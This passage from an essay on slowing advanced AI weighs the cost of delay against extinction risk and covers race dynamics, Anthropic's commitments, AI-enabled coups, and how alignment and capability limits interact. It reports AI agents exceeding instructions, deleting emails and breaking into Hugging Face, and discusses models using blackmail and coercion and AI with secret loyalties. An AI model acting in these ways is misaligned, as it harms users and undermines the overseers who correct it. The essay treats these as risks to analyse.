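Delaying advanced AI also means that some people die whom it could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths. But if a year's delay reduced the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about 8 million of the people alive today in expectation. Delay is therefore very valuable if it lowers the risk even slightly, though it could raise the risk if careful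 developers stop and careless ones overtake them.

Rivalry makes that a serious worry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's second essay, in which he writes that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that Chinese models rarely trail them by more than 6–12 months. Yet in his first essay he hopes for an extra year or two. By his figures, American companies that took this time while their Chinese rivals continued at full speed would probably lose their lead. This risk is one of his reasons for calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

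The lead may be more secure than these figures suggest. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Chinese companies would go on to push the frontier very far by themselves. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. The answer would help show whether Amodei objects only to pausing alone, which an agreement by others to pause could resolve, or also to losing the benefits, which would remain a problem even if everyone paused.

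Companies in the same country can't easily agree to slow down either. A deal between competitors to release fewer products could count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Critics also suspect the leading companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. If they're right, that is a good reason to have someone else write the rules, though the companies' rules could still be good.

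Anthropic's other decisions have made some people doubt its commitment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a critic's list of these decisions, which includes making deals for $500 billion of computing power and dropping a promise to slow down or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered by listing costly decisions that support the opposite view, such as delaying the company's Mythos model.

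Limiting AI systems' capabilities wouldn't make them considerate, even if everyone obeyed the limits. An indifferent settler who is too weak to take the valley may still let his cattle into the inhabitants' crops at night. The agents that deleted emails, damaged a company's records and broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were all far below superintelligence. A cap keeps each of these harms small, but millions of agents could cause a lot of them.

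### The power gap between people

An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would have no reason to take over for itself, but it would make a takeover easier for an owner who wanted one. A ruler who cares nothing for the people in a valley still needs soldiers to seize it, and some of them may care enough to refuse. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's government in October 1989, the security forces didn't fire on them, but obedient machines would have if ordered to.

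In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. They are particularly worried about systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use. The American settlers who could call on a standing army to fight for them had less reason to negotiate, and the owner of an AI army wouldn't even need taxpayers to keep supporting it.

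Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, also trace the danger to human power. They see blackmail as one end of a range that includes ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts that people have little choice but to accept. Language models have learned this whole range from human writing, so they may use coercion when they have great power over someone, as people often have done. They think very capable AI is dangerous mainly because it amplifies human power and conflicts faster than institutions can adjust, not because it has hostile intent. They argue this from theory and don't test it, but it suggests that reducing an imbalance of power may sometimes prevent coercion that training only discourages.

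Limits on AI don't automatically reduce the imbalance between people. Someone has to enforce them, and a government that could stop every other AI project could also exempt its own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's proposal to slow AI while keeping the United States and its allies ahead of China, partly by restricting exports of advanced chips. This would narrow the gap between AI and people but deliberately preserve one between countries. Its supporters are relying on the values of the governments that stay ahead. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed rather than one, which would spread power more widely but make a slowdown harder to organise.

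How much the settler cares about the weaker group therefore still matters when the settler is human and the AI only carries out his orders. Developers can reduce the danger by training AI systems to refuse some orders, as a decent soldier would. But this means giving the systems values of their own and accepting that they will sometimes disobey people.

### When one safeguard fails

Neither alignment nor capability limits will be perfect, so it is worth asking what would happen if one failed while the other held.

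| | Limits hold | Limits fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment succeeds** | Useful systems that people can overrule | Good treatment for as long as the system's values last |
| **Alignment fails** | Limited harms that people can usually correct | Harm that people may be unable to stop |

If only alignment fails, people get more years like 2026. Agents exceed their instructions and sometimes do real damage, but developers can usually recover by switching them off, studying what went wrong and training them again. If only the limits fail, life could be better than this, perhaps much better. But everything would depend on the system's values, which nobody knows how to check, and people would have no way to correct the system if those values changed or if an early mistake in them mattered only later.

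This favours keeping limits for as long as alignment is uncertain, although it doesn't show that limits are easier to maintain. A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs buildings, chips and a lot of electricity. But as methods improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computing power, so a fixed limit on hardware slowly stops working. Thieves can also copy a model's weights without building anything.

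Having both safeguards helps less if the same pressures weaken both. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of failing and limits have a 40% chance. If the two are independent, both fail 12% of the time. Now suppose there is an even chance of an all-out race between companies. In a race, alignment fails 50% of the time and limits fail 70% of the time. Without a race, each fails 10% of the time. The overall chances are still 30% and 40%, but the two safeguards now fail together 18% of the time. Preventing the race would reduce this to 1%, so agreements between rivals may protect people even if they don't directly improve either safeguard.

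Limits might also make alignment more likely to succeed by giving researchers time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he expects the same amount of time to be more useful now.

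This is plausible if the time goes to the right work. Moving staff to safety research, as Anthropic has done, helps more than leaving a data centre idle. A pause could also lead to a sudden jump when it ended, if companies had kept buying chips and improving their methods. Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one extra year, the shorter of the two figures Amodei wants.

Nobody knows whether a year or two would be enough. If researchers still couldn't verify a superintelligence's values by then, ending the slowdown on schedule would recreate the danger it was meant to prevent. The 2025 statement avoids this by setting conditions instead of a date, but the ban it calls for might then last for decades. A government that slows AI development to give alignment researchers more time has to decide in advance what evidence would persuade it to end the slowdown.
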